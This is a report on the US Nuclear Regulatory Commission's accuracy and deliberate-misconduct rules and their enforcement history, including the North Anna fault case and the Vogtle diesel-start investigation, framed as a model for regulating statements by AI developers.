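# US nuclear rules on accurate information and deliberate misconduct, and their use as a model for AI safety claims

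## The two rules and the agency that enforces them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and oversees civilian nuclear power plants and many other users of radioactive material. Its accuracy rule, section 50.9 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9), requires companies that hold or seek a licence to give the NRC complete and accurate information and to keep complete and accurate records. Its deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, lets the NRC act against anyone in the industry, including a technician or a supplier's clerk, who knowingly causes a violation or knowingly submits false information.

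Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have more recently written provisions on false statements by companies that develop advanced AI. These provisions have little history, so this report compares them with the nuclear rules, whose decades-long record includes fines, bans and criminal trials.

### Why the NRC depends on what licensees say

A licensee is a company or other body that holds an NRC licence, for example to run a reactor. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists for subjects such as fire protection, but they check only a sample of the pumps, repair jobs and log pages. The licensee's own staff run the tests, record the results and report what goes wrong.

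The legal scheme also depends on those reports. The NRC's Enforcement Policy sets out how the agency assesses and handles apparent violations. In it, the NRC (2026) presumes that compliance with its regulations gives the public adequate protection. That presumption is only as reliable as the evidence of compliance, most of which licensees write.

Information reaches the NRC in several ways. A company applying to build and run a reactor submits a safety analysis, which describes the design, the site and the accidents the plant has to withstand. Once the plant is running, the licensee must report certain events. It reports the serious ones by telephone within hours, and many of them again in writing within 60 days. Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC can also send a licensee formal written questions and require answers under oath or affirmation, to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke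 the licence. Licensees also keep control-room logs, test results, repair histories and training files. Most of these records never leave the plant, but an inspector may ask to see them.

Some of those records determine whether the NRC reviews a matter at all. A licensee may change its plant without prior NRC approval if it concludes, in its own evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, that the change stays within set limits. If the evaluation is wrong, the NRC may never learn that it had something to review.

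### The accuracy rule: 10 CFR 50.9

Paragraph (a) applies to any information an applicant or licensee provides to the Commission. The text, as given in the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, does not require the information to be written or sworn, so it can cover a letter, a slide shown at a meeting or an answer to an inspector's question.

The paragraph applies equally to information that a statute, regulation, order or licence condition requires the company to keep. A false entry in a required log therefore breaks the rule even if no inspector ever reads it. The rule does not cover a notebook that an engineer keeps by choice, unless the company sends the notebook's contents to the NRC.

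The information must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". "Complete" rules out true statements that omit inconvenient facts. "Material" limits the requirement to information that could influence the regulator, a definition that came from a dispute over the North Anna plant in Virginia.

Paragraph (a) does not mention state of mind. A company that passes on a contractor's wrong figure in good faith has violated it, provided the figure mattered. The NRC considers intent later, when it decides how serious the violation was and what to do about it. This makes checking the responsibility of the company, which has the plant, the staff and the files. It also lets the NRC find a violation without proving what anyone in the company was thinking.

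Paragraph (b) requires a licensee or applicant to notify the administrator of the NRC's regional office within two working days of identifying information as having a significant implication for public health and safety, or for the common defence and security. The duty covers only information that no other reporting rule already covers, such as a new calculation that casts doubt on a safety assumption but fits no category of reportable event.

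A company violates paragraph (b) only if it fails to report something that it has itself identified as significant. A company that sees a crack but doesn't grasp its significance has not violated this paragraph, even if the significance was obvious to others, though it may well have violated other rules. This gives companies an incentive not to look hard for problems, since they would then identify fewer that they have to report. But if companies had to report everything that later turned out to matter, none could be sure of complying, and cautious ones would send the regional offices an overwhelming number of reports. The text also leaves open whose recognition counts as that of "the licensee". If an engineer recognizes a problem's significance weeks before a vice-president does, it is unclear when the two-day reporting period begins.

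### The deliberate misconduct rule: 10 CFR 50.5

According to *Deliberate misconduct* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations, the rule binds licensees, applicants and their employees. It also binds contractors (including suppliers and consultants), subcontractors, and the employees of both, if they knowingly provide goods or services that relate to the licensee's activities. Because of the word "knowingly", the rule does not cover a valve maker who sells through a wholesaler with no idea that the valve will end up in a reactor.

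Paragraph (a)(1) forbids deliberate misconduct that causes a licensee or applicant to violate an NRC rule, an order or a term of its licence. It also covers misconduct that would have caused a violation if it had not been detected. A technician who forges a test record still breaks the rule if his supervisor spots the forgery before it goes into the file.

Paragraph (a)(2) forbids a person to deliberately submit information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that is material to the NRC. The rule also applies to information submitted to a licensee, an applicant, or one of their contractors or subcontractors. A welder who knowingly gives a subcontractor a forged certificate has therefore broken the rule, even if no government official has seen the certificate. Much of the information in NRC files originates several companies down the chain of contractors, and the people who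 pass it upward may believe it is true.

Paragraph (c) defines deliberate misconduct for the purposes of (a)(1) as an intentional act or omission that the person knows either would put the licensee or applicant in violation of an NRC requirement, or breaks a requirement, procedure, instruction, contract, purchase order or policy of one of the companies involved. The second condition matters a good deal in practice because few technicians can cite federal regulations, but they know the plant's written procedures, and the NRC can build a case on that knowledge.

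A breach of company policy falls under paragraph (a)(1) only if it causes a violation of an NRC requirement or would have caused one. For example, the paragraph does not cover an employee who knowingly breaks company policy by padding his expenses.

Carelessness, even gross carelessness, also falls outside Rule 50.5, because the rule requires actual knowledge. The NRC uses "careless disregard" for acting with indifference to whether a requirement is being broken. It classes both careless disregard and deliberate violations as "willful", but Rule 50.5 covers only deliberate violations.

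Suppose a technician must read a pressure gauge every shift and enter the figure in a log that the licence requires. If he misreads the gauge and the error is material, his employer has violated the accuracy rule, but he has not violated 50.5, the deliberate misconduct rule. If he invents the figure without reading the gauge, his employer has still violated the accuracy rule, even if no manager knew, and the NRC can also proceed against him. If his supervisor believes the invented figure and copies it into a letter to the NRC, the company has given the agency false information, but the supervisor has not violated 50.5.

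| | Accuracy rule (50.9) | Deliberate misconduct rule (50.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Applicants and licensees | Applicants, licensees, contractors and subcontractors, and the employees of all of them |
| State of mind | None under (a); under (b), the company must have identified the information as significant | An intentional act or omission, with knowledge of the breach or of the falsehood |
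| What it forbids | Materially incomplete or inaccurate information, in submissions or in required records; silence about information identified as significant | Causing a licensee's or applicant's violation; submitting materially false or incomplete information to the NRC or to a company in the chain |

### What the NRC can do about a violation

The agency has these sanctions at its disposal:

- A notice of violation is a formal written finding that a company or person broke a requirement, with or without a fine.
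- A civil penalty is a fine that the agency itself imposes; the 2026 maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).
- A confirmatory order makes a licensee's agreed corrective steps legally binding, often after mediation.
- A barring order prohibits a named person from NRC-licensed work for a set time or permanently.
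- Referral to prosecutors hands the matter to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to bring criminal charges.

The NRC's response depends first on how it grades the violation, on a scale from severity level I, the most serious, to level IV. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), level IV violations generally end without a formal citation, while levels I to III go into an escalated process that leads to a notice of violation and possibly a fine. For operating reactors, the NRC also grades inspection findings by significance, using colours from green to red. Willful violations always go through the severity-level process, which the agency calls traditional enforcement, so a lie about a minor valve can draw a heavier response than an honest failure of the same valve.

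Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that, under the revised Enforcement Policy, the NRC will typically ask a company for more extensive corrective action in a mediated settlement than it would expect from the ordinary process. In July 2026, the NRC added the same point to the manual its enforcement staff use. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists another addition, on individual enforcement against "allegers" who themselves engaged in deliberate misconduct. An alleger is someone, often an insider, who reports a possible safety problem or wrongdoing to the agency. The person best placed to report a forged record is sometimes the one who forged it or someone who was present, and a rule that punishes individuals gives that person a reason to keep quiet.

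### Where the rules stand in 2026

The NRC has near-identical versions of both rules in the parts of its code that govern other kinds of licence. The newest versions are in Part 53, a framework for licensing reactors of any technology, which the NRC finalised in March 2026. Part 53 took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's Federal Register notice.

Section 53.070, the Part 53 accuracy rule, extends the duty to holders of permits, design certifications and standard design approvals, and to applicants for them (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*). These companies may sell a reactor design without ever running a plant. Section 53.050 adds design applicants, holders of design approvals and their employees to the list of people barred from deliberate misconduct (eCFR, *Deliberate misconduct*). The wording otherwise barely differs from Part 50. Part 53 keeps the two-working-day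 deadline, the "material respects" standard and the definition of deliberate misconduct.

Part 53 came out during a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, which President Trump ordered on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules. In March 2026 officials said that they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by 1 September more than a dozen of the order's rules had final dates in 2027, after the deadline, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker built from the NRC's planning pages.

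Nothing so far indicates that the revision changes 50.5 or 50.9, though the evidence is firmer for 50.5. In December 2025, in response to a separate executive order, the NRC (2025) proposed a "Sunset Rule" that would add conditional expiry dates to certain regulations. In January 2026 it completed a rule that affected 39 parts of its code, including Part 50. On 10 June 2026, however, 50.5 still had its January 1998 wording and no expiry date. For 50.9, the NRC's website still gave the December 1987 wording in October 2025, and the agency then wrote almost the same words into Part 53, which suggests that it did not mean to drop the rule.

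Two large proposals to amend Part 50 were still open in September. The one issued in July runs to 553 pages and contains 17 measures. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, describes measures on matters such as construction, siting, quality assurance and licence renewal. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) summarises the other proposal, which covers event reports, defect reports and record-keeping, among other things. Neither summary mentions a change to 50.5 or 50.9. The proposals therefore probably leave both rules unchanged, but this is not certain, because a summary can miss a small amendment and the NRC's own list names only the parts that each proposal affects. The tracker listed February and March 2027 as the expected dates for the final versions.

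The rules finished in the autumn of 2026 also seem to leave the two duties unchanged. In October the NRC decided to let applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still identify differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Because 50.9 applies to whatever an applicant provides, a company that submits another agency's figures is as responsible for them as for its own. A rule on hearing procedure followed on 3 November. Its new hearing tracks do not apply to enforcement cases, including challenges to a fine or a ban, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

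The revision could still change a good deal about what the two rules cover without amending either one, because their scope depends on other regulations. The records half of 50.9 covers only records that some other provision requires. The September proposal would reduce routine record-keeping, and that half of the rule would no longer require the dropped records to be accurate. If the NRC stops requiring a certain kind of event report, the information may still fall under paragraph (b), but the company would then judge for itself what is significant instead of applying a fixed criterion. The July proposal would also let licensees make more changes to their plants without prior approval, based on their own risk calculations.

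All of this means the NRC must take more on trust while it has fewer experienced people to notice problems. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, and the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. The executive order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). This leaves reviewers less time for a second round of questions, so they depend more on the first answer being complete.

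## North Anna: an unreported fault and the meaning of a material false statement

The accuracy rule dates from 1987, but most of its substance comes from an earlier dispute over a power station in Virginia. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned to build four reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County. Several of the statements it made to federal regulators between 1968 and 1973 about the rock beneath the site were wrong.

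### The fault in the excavations

VEPCO evaluated the site in 1968. In 1970 a local geology professor, John Funkhouser, warned that serious faulting was evident there, and at least one VEPCO employee heard the warning. A fault is a break in rock along which the two sides have slipped, and further slipping can damage structures built on it. In 1971 VEPCO obtained construction permits for the first two reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work later passed to the NRC. VEPCO later explained that its resident engineer had not understood the warning's significance and had not passed it to his superiors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975).

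In April 1973 VEPCO began its own study of the faulting. About a week later, on 30 April, it issued its final safety analysis report for the first two reactors, which stated that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected".

The North Anna Environmental Coalition, a citizens' group based in Charlottesville, made the matter public. In August 1973 it asked the regulators to reopen the construction proceedings and charged that VEPCO officials had known of a fault since February 1970. Investigations that year by VEPCO, independent geologists and government officials confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors.

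Judge Van Pelt (1976), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recounted that the agency issued a show-cause order to suspend all work pending a study of the fault. It then held a twelve-day hearing that produced 2,593 pages of testimony. The main question was whether the fault was "capable", the regulations' term for a fault with certain signs of recent or continuing activity. A fault qualified if it had moved at or near the surface in the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly in the past 500,000, if it had a record of earthquakes directly related to it, or if its structure tied it so closely to another capable fault that the two could be expected to move together.

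Much of the evidence came from saprolite, a fragile layer of weathered rock that lay 80 to 100 feet deep over the bedrock. The fault ran up through this layer, so any slip after the saprolite formed would have damaged it. Geologists examined the saprolite under microscopes and found no damage. Even on the most cautious estimate of the saprolite's age, the fault had not moved for more than 500,000 years. A mineral from cracks that cut across the fault was at least 250 million years old, which suggested that the fault had been still for far longer.

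In June 1974 the agency concluded that the fault was not capable. Under that finding, the site was as stable as one with no fault, and the first two reactors needed no design changes. The Washington court upheld the decision in 1976. The false-statement case against VEPCO therefore rested on the company's withholding of information that its regulators needed to judge the danger for themselves, not on any danger to the public.

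### Twelve false statements, then seven

In May 1974, while the safety question was still open, the agency began a separate inquiry into what VEPCO had told it. A licensing board, a three-member panel that hears disputes inside the agency, took the case. The coalition had alleged 24 false statements, and the parties agreed to cut the list to 19.

In April 1975 the board notified VEPCO that it had found 12 material false statements. In September it fined the company $5,000 for each, the maximum for a single violation, or $60,000 in all. It also ordered VEPCO to issue a policy statement on its duty to submit safety matters to the NRC, to assess whether its management could carry out that policy, and to report on its contracts for work related to licence applications.

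VEPCO's main defence was that it had believed every statement at the time. The board agreed that it had, but considered this irrelevant. It reasoned that although a fine may not deter innocent acts, it can deter ignorance by giving a company a reason to gather its information more carefully. The board also rejected the excuse that VEPCO's resident engineer had kept the professor's warning to himself. It treated the company as knowing whatever its employees had learned, since otherwise a licensee could escape responsibility whenever an employee or contractor failed to inform it.

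Lester Kornblith, one of the three members, dissented in part. The agency had changed its reporting requirements several times between 1968 and 1973, and he thought this excused some of the statements. He counted only six as false, but he considered one so serious that he would have treated it as a continuing violation and fined VEPCO $75,000 for it alone.

The board declined to suspend or revoke the construction permits, noting that the fault was inactive, that the public would need the electricity and that VEPCO had not set out to deceive anyone. Environmental Law Reporter found these reasons weak. It argued that regulators need adverse information early so that they can assess it independently, and that a harmless outcome does not excuse the delay. It suspected that the board's real concern was the $600 million VEPCO had already invested in the site. The coalition had asked for fines of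 $705,000, while the largest total fine before this case had been $5,000. VEPCO announced that it would pass the cost on to its customers, but the board forbade it.

Both sides appealed. An appeal board within the agency ruled in April 1976, and later that year the Commission reduced the number of false statements from 12 to seven and the fine to $32,500. It cleared VEPCO of the rest of the 19 charges. The seven included written statements in VEPCO's preliminary safety analysis report and the company's failure to hand over certain geological reports, according to a summary that NRC chairman Zech (1986) sent to a member of Congress.

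Both sides appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. VEPCO argued that the Commission had misread its statute and lacked evidence. The coalition argued that the Commission had wrongly excused some statements and that the fine was so low that it was an abuse of discretion. On 28 February 1978, in *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the court affirmed the Commission's order in full. By then the Justice Department had recommended against prosecuting VEPCO under the separate criminal statute on false statements.

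### What makes a statement false and material

The statute in question was section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which says that "any license may be revoked for any material false statement in the application". The section also covers statements of fact required under section 182, which lets the agency demand further written information from an applicant or licensee. Section 234 also lets the agency impose fines. The Commission read "material false statement" broadly in three respects.

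A company can make a material false statement without knowing that it is false. VEPCO was liable even though the parties had stipulated that it believed its statements, and though the coalition did not claim before the court that it had meant to deceive.

A statement is material if "a reasonable staff member should consider" the information in doing the job. The NRC has also described information as material if it has a natural tendency or capability to influence an agency decision-maker. Under either wording, the NRC does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or would have decided differently. The North Anna fault, for example, changed nothing in the end, but a competent reviewer had to look into it, and the agency held a twelve-day hearing when it learned of the fault. The test also uses the viewpoint of someone who understands the subject. The coalition had wanted the standard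 of an ordinary reasonable citizen, which would probably have made more statements material, because a lay person might worry about geological details that an expert would dismiss.

The Commission also applied the phrase "material false statement" to "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions". VEPCO's alleged omissions included twice failing to present evidence of suspected faulting at the construction-permit hearings, and failing to give its geology consultant's reports to the licensing board or the NRC staff. Counting silence as a statement is the least natural of the three readings, since a person who says nothing has not made a statement in the everyday sense. The Commission argued on practical grounds that it needed full information to do its work, and that a company could deprive it of that information as easily by leaving things out as by getting them wrong.

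The Fourth Circuit endorsed all three readings in a short unsigned opinion. It adopted the Commission's reasons and added little beyond finding that the strict interpretation fitted the legislative history and the agency's duty to protect public health and safety.

Two of the charges on which the Commission had cleared VEPCO concerned a consultant's opinions, and the coalition feared that companies could now avoid liability by relying on their experts. The judges replied that the consultant had sincerely held his opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. They saw no sign that the Commission would excuse an applicant who submitted an opinion that nobody genuinely held, or who presented a false statement of fact as an opinion. A company is therefore not liable for an expert's mistaken opinion if the expert believes it and has investigated properly,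 but honest belief does not excuse a false statement of fact.

### One label for honest errors and lies

Over the next ten years the NRC applied this reading in a wide range of cases. Zech's summary lists 24 enforcement actions after North Anna. Some involved plain dishonesty. The manager of American Testing Laboratories willfully made false statements to an inspector, and the NRC revoked the company's licence in 1983. Others seem to have involved little more than carelessness. Alexandria Hospital misstated how many physicians it had authorised to use radioactive materials. An Ohio utility gave an incomplete answer about its use of herbicides and their effect on an endangered species. The Brunswick plant in North Carolina told the NRC that it had corrected a list of equipment, but some entries were still wrong six months later.

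The NRC called all of these "material false statements". The phrase made sense as a technical term, but most people who heard it took it to mean lying. The NRC could apply it both to a utility that had sent in an outdated list and to a laboratory manager who had misled an inspector.

The Commission discussed alternatives for years. The index of documents enclosed with Zech's summary lists staff proposals, votes and objections from 1982 to 1986. Congressman Sam Gejdenson worried that the NRC would limit the label "material false statement" to written and sworn statements, which would have let people say false things in meetings. Zech assured him that the Commission had told its staff that the label should still cover some unsworn oral statements. Meanwhile, a committee heard 46 witnesses from the NRC's staff, licensees, industry groups, and law and consulting firms, and many spoke about the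 policy.

The NRC proposed a new rule in March 1987, and the Commission approved it on 2 December. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo by the Commission's secretary, contains the version it approved, with handwritten changes. The final text appeared on 31 December as *Completeness and Accuracy of Information* in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (volume 52, page 49362).

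The Commission's solution was to write the duty to provide accurate information into regulations that do not contain the words "material false statement". It could then cite and fine a company for wrong information without appearing to call it a liar.

### Objections to the 1987 rule

Twenty-three organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, among them utilities, law firms, citizens' groups and a medical physicist. Most welcomed the narrower use of the label, but a few argued that its bad connotations were useful, because companies would report more promptly and fully if any serious error might be given the label. The Commission thought that the label had lost its force through overuse, and would do more good if the NRC kept it for egregious cases. It also thought that some people withheld information because they feared the label. Neither the Commission nor these critics offered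 data on how the label affected reporting.

Another commenter complained that the new rule did not define "material false statement". The Commission refused to add a definition, and the Justice Department supported the refusal. Prosecutors use a similar phrase in criminal cases, and a civil definition from the NRC might have caused confusion between the civil and criminal meanings.

A commenter also objected to the term "careless disregard", which the proposal used to illustrate when the label might still fit. The commenter thought the term belonged with negligence, whereas the NRC said it was reserving the label for cases with an element of intent. Commissioner Carr proposed a reply that largely accepted the point. He wrote that careless disregard goes beyond simple negligence and connotes recklessness or "callous indifference toward one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions".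 On this definition, an engineer who misses a typing error is negligent at most, but one who has good reason to doubt a figure and sends it in anyway, not caring whether it is right, shows careless disregard.

Some commenters questioned the NRC's legal authority. One argued that section 186, read literally, covers only licence applications and answers to formal questions under section 182. The Commission conceded that this argument could be made, but answered that the Fourth Circuit had accepted a broader reading and that the new rule also rested on other parts of the Atomic Energy Act, including the Commission's general power to make regulations. This gave the duty a firmer legal basis than it had in the North Anna case, where it depended on the meaning of "material false statement" in section 186.

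The word "complete" worried people who had to keep records. One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the NRC expected internal quality-assurance records to meet the same standard as documents prepared for the agency. The Commission replied that required records had always had to reflect the work they documented, and that the rule did not require licensees to keep any new records. It also reassured applicants that a reviewer's follow-up question does not by itself mean that their first answer was incomplete.

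Paragraph (b), the duty to notify the NRC of significant information, drew the most opposition. Commenters called it vague and predicted that cautious licensees would submit too many reports. The Commission answered that licensees would not have to guess what the NRC might consider material, and that the NRC could look for objective signs that a licensee had recognised the information as significant. But it dropped a proposal to place the same duty directly on individual reactor operators.

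### What the rule kept, and when the old label still applies

The Commission said it was creating no new obligations. Paragraph (a) kept the North Anna standard, including liability for innocent errors and for omissions. The NRC also kept its full range of sanctions, from issuing a notice of violation to revoking a licence. The rule applied the same wording to many kinds of licence, where earlier requirements had been scattered and uneven.

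It did narrow the duty to volunteer information. In 1976 the Commission had said that a company must pass on anything material to the licensing decision, even if it came from an unexpected source. Paragraph (b) covers only what the company has identified as significant. The Commission justified this partly by the specific reporting rules it had written since 1976, which left fewer gaps. The change might have helped VEPCO. If its resident engineer really did not appreciate the professor's warning, the company could have argued that it had identified nothing significant in 1970 and so had nothing to report. The sentence in its 1973 safety report that denied any suspicion of faulting would still have violated paragraph (a).

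The NRC still reserves the old label, "material false statement", for rare, egregious cases. The approved text gives two examples. One is a written or sworn statement by someone who knows that it is inaccurate or incomplete, or who shows careless disregard for whether it is. The other is an unsworn oral statement, for which the NRC must have clearly demonstrable knowledge of the falsehood. The staff must consult the Commission before using the term. The term adds stigma but no legal power, because the NRC can impose any of its sanctions without it.

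The phrase also remains in the statute, and the NRC has continued to rely on it there. The 1987 rule did not discuss companies, such as suppliers, that send the NRC information without holding or seeking a licence. In response to a petition, the NRC (2015) sought comment on extending the accuracy duty to them and considered the idea suitable for a new rule, but it later dropped the project. RadWaste Monitor reported that the agency had found only one safety-significant case that existing rules did not address, and had noted that it could still revoke licences for material false statements. That power is of little use against suppliers without a licence.

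### One wrong number, judged three ways

Suppose a licensee writes to the NRC that an emergency cooling pump delivered 520 gallons a minute in its last test. The plant's safety analysis requires at least 400.

If the test sheet gives 519, the letter is inaccurate but not in any material respect. No reasonable reviewer should treat a pump that delivers 519 gallons differently from one that delivers 520, so the company has not violated paragraph (a).

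Now suppose the sheet gives 380, and a clerk copied the 520 from the line for another pump. Everyone who signed the letter believed it. The error is material because it hides the pump's failure to meet the requirement, even if the reviewer who received the letter never read that page. The company has violated the rule, and the severity of the violation depends on what the NRC would probably have done with the right number. Under the enforcement policy that accompanied the 1987 rule, the violation is severity level III if the NRC would have made substantial further inquiries, such as an extra inspection. It is level II if the NRC would have changed its regulatory position or issued a show-cause order. In neither case would the NRC call the letter a material false statement. If the company promptly finds and corrects the error before the NRC relies on the figure or questions it, the agency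 will generally take no action.

Finally, suppose the manager who signs the letter has seen the 380 figure and sends 520 anyway. The violation of paragraph (a) is the same, but it is now willful, which puts it at level I or II. The NRC may call the letter a material false statement. It may also do so if the manager did not know the true figure but had been told the pump data were unreliable and did not care.

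The manager's rank has limited effect on the severity level, because the enforcement policy counts anyone from a first-line supervisor upwards as a "licensee official", whose knowledge or carelessness can raise that level. *Material False Statement (MFS) Rule* (Davis, 1987), written in July 1987 by the head of the NRC's regional office in Illinois, objected that a foreman in the radioactive-waste department who deliberately gave incomplete information would fall into level I alongside a company president who did the same. The Commission kept the broad definition but wrote that violations would "normally" follow the listed grades, which left the staff some room to treat such a foreman more leniently.

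## Vogtle: an employee's allegation and how investigators establish wrongdoing

Whether a wrong figure is an honest error or a lie depends on what the people who supplied it knew. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a manager's secret tape recordings gave the NRC an unusual amount of evidence on that question. The NRC's investigators and enforcement staff reached different conclusions from much the same evidence.

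### The count of diesel starts

Even when shut down, a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, and emergency diesel generators supply it if the grid fails. On 20 March 1990, Vogtle's first reactor was idle for refuelling, and mechanics had taken apart one of its two diesels (1B) for maintenance. Hayes (1993), in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP)*, recounted that a truck accident in the switchyard then cut off outside power. The other diesel (1A) tripped (shut itself down) twice. By the time operators got it running, 36 minutes after the power failed, the reactor's coolant had warmed by about 46 degrees Fahrenheit.

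Three days later Stewart Ebneter, who ran the NRC's regional office in Atlanta, barred the plant from restarting until he was satisfied that it could operate safely. The Georgia Power Company, which owned and operated the plant, had to persuade him that the diesels were reliable. It made its case in a presentation and a letter on 9 April, and the NRC approved the restart on 12 April.

Georgia Power described the diesel tests to the NRC four times that year. A team of NRC staff called the Vogtle Coordinating Group (1994) later compared each account with the plant's records.

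| Date in 1990 | What Georgia Power told the NRC | What the NRC staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April, presentation and letter | Since 20 March, 1A had started 18 times and 1B 19 times, with no failures or problems | Three of the 19 starts had problems, and 1B had only 12 consecutive starts without one |
| 19 April, event report | Each diesel had started at least 18 times without trouble after a "comprehensive test program" | The true figures were 10 for 1A and 12 for 1B |
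| 29 June, cover letter to a revised report | Record-keeping practices and the definition of the test programme's end explained the discrepancy | Mistakes by staff explained it, and the company had still not corrected its April letter |
| 30 August, letter | People had confused a "successful start" with a "valid test", and one person had miscounted | That confusion did not cause the error, and the letter omitted a senior manager's part in it |

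Both counts for diesel 1B are 12, but this is a coincidence because they cover different periods. In the three problem starts, 1B tripped on 22 March because of high oil temperature, tripped on 23 March because of low pressure, and set off a high-temperature alarm on 24 March.

George Bockhold, Vogtle's general manager, asked a superintendent named Jimmy Cash to make the first count of successful starts. Cash gathered the figures over a weekend and reported the totals orally. Both men considered a start successful if the engine started properly and reached the required voltage and frequency. The three problem starts met that test, since none of the faults would have stopped the diesel from working in an emergency. But Georgia Power told the NRC that there had been no problems or failures, which was a stronger claim than Cash's count was meant to support.

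### Mosbaugh's allegation

Allen Mosbaugh, Vogtle's acting assistant general manager for plant support, reported to Bockhold. On 19 April he and another manager warned two colleagues that diesel 1B had tripped after 20 March. They said the April letter was therefore wrong and that the company was about to repeat the error in its event report.

Senior managers discussed the draft by telephone later that day. Kenneth McCoy, the vice-president responsible for Vogtle, asked Bockhold to confirm that his count began only after the comprehensive test programme. Bockhold confirmed it, and the managers added that condition to the report. According to the NRC's investigators, nobody on the call knew when the programme had ended. Mosbaugh joined the call partway through and recorded it.

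He had been taping conversations at the plant for months without telling Georgia Power or the NRC. He later said he did so because he expected the company to punish him for reporting safety concerns and because he wanted evidence of wrongdoing. In January he had sent the NRC an anonymous allegation about a deliberate breach of the plant's operating limits, and investigators substantiated it. In June he came forward under a promise of confidentiality and submitted more allegations.

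Georgia Power learned of the tapes in early September, during a Labor Department case between Mosbaugh and the company, and suspended him at once. On 11 September he and a former colleague, Marvin Hobby, filed a public petition for the NRC to act against the company. Two days later investigators took possession of the tapes. Georgia Power dismissed Mosbaugh on 8 October.

### How the NRC opens an investigation

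The investigators came from the NRC's Office of Investigations (OI). According to the *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal 2025, the NRC set up OI in April 1982, with support from the Justice Department and Congress, to improve the quality of its investigations. It staffs the office mainly with experienced criminal investigators from agencies such as the FBI and the Secret Service. OI can investigate licensees, applicants, contractors, suppliers and the people who work for them.

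An allegation first goes to an allegation review board, a panel of NRC managers and specialists, for screening. The board may send inspectors, ask the licensee to look into the matter or request an OI investigation. The choice depends largely on whether the allegation suggests wrongdoing, because inspectors can deal with a faulty pump or a missed test without OI. OI can also open a case on its own initiative.

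In Mosbaugh's case the NRC began with an inspection. Its Office of Investigations and regional staff interviewed him in July 1990, and a special team examined his claims at the plant from 6 to 17 August. The team told Georgia Power that the company had still not clarified the April figures, which led to the letter of 30 August. Georgia Power later argued that the NRC had assured a company vice-president during the visit that the question of intentional error was closed.

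It was soon reopened. After the petition and the inspection, Ebneter asked OI on 1 November to find out whether senior managers had given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information, and whether they had done so deliberately. In June 1991 he added a question about Patrick McDonald, an executive vice-president. McDonald had written in the company's reply to the petition that George Hairston, the senior vice-president for nuclear operations, did not take part in the call of 19 April, but Mosbaugh's tape showed that he did.

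### How OI inferred what people knew

OI substantiates an allegation if the evidence shows it is more likely than not to be true. This is the civil standard of proof, called the preponderance of the evidence, and it is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The investigators interviewed 27 people, some more than once. Eight were current or former NRC employees, who could describe what the company had told them. The Atomic Energy Act lets the agency take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, and OI used a subpoena to question Cash in 1993. Mosbaugh also gave OI 277 tapes, of which it kept 76 and cited conversations from 22, according to *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1995).

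Nobody confessed to lying, so OI had to infer what people knew from what they did. Larry Robinson, the lead investigator, explained the reasoning about Bockhold in an OI memorandum of October 1994. Bockhold had told Cash to leave out starts with significant problems. He then presented the resulting numbers under the heading "Diesel Testing" and approved a letter that denied any failures or problems in the starts since 20 March. Robinson considered this a deliberately incomplete picture, whether or not the number 19 was correct.

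Robinson also found a motive. Bockhold said in his 1993 interview that he needed a significant number of successful starts, and that he would have run the engine more times if Cash had reported too few. Bockhold never told Cash to count only consecutive starts, or to begin the count after technicians had replaced or recalibrated the faulty sensors. Robinson thought the most likely reason was that either instruction could have lowered the total.

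This is plausible, but so is a more innocent explanation. Bockhold may have assumed, without checking, that Cash understood which period mattered. His readiness to run the engine again could suggest that he thought it would start reliably. The vague instruction fits either explanation, so OI's case against him depended heavily on the wording of the slide and the letter.

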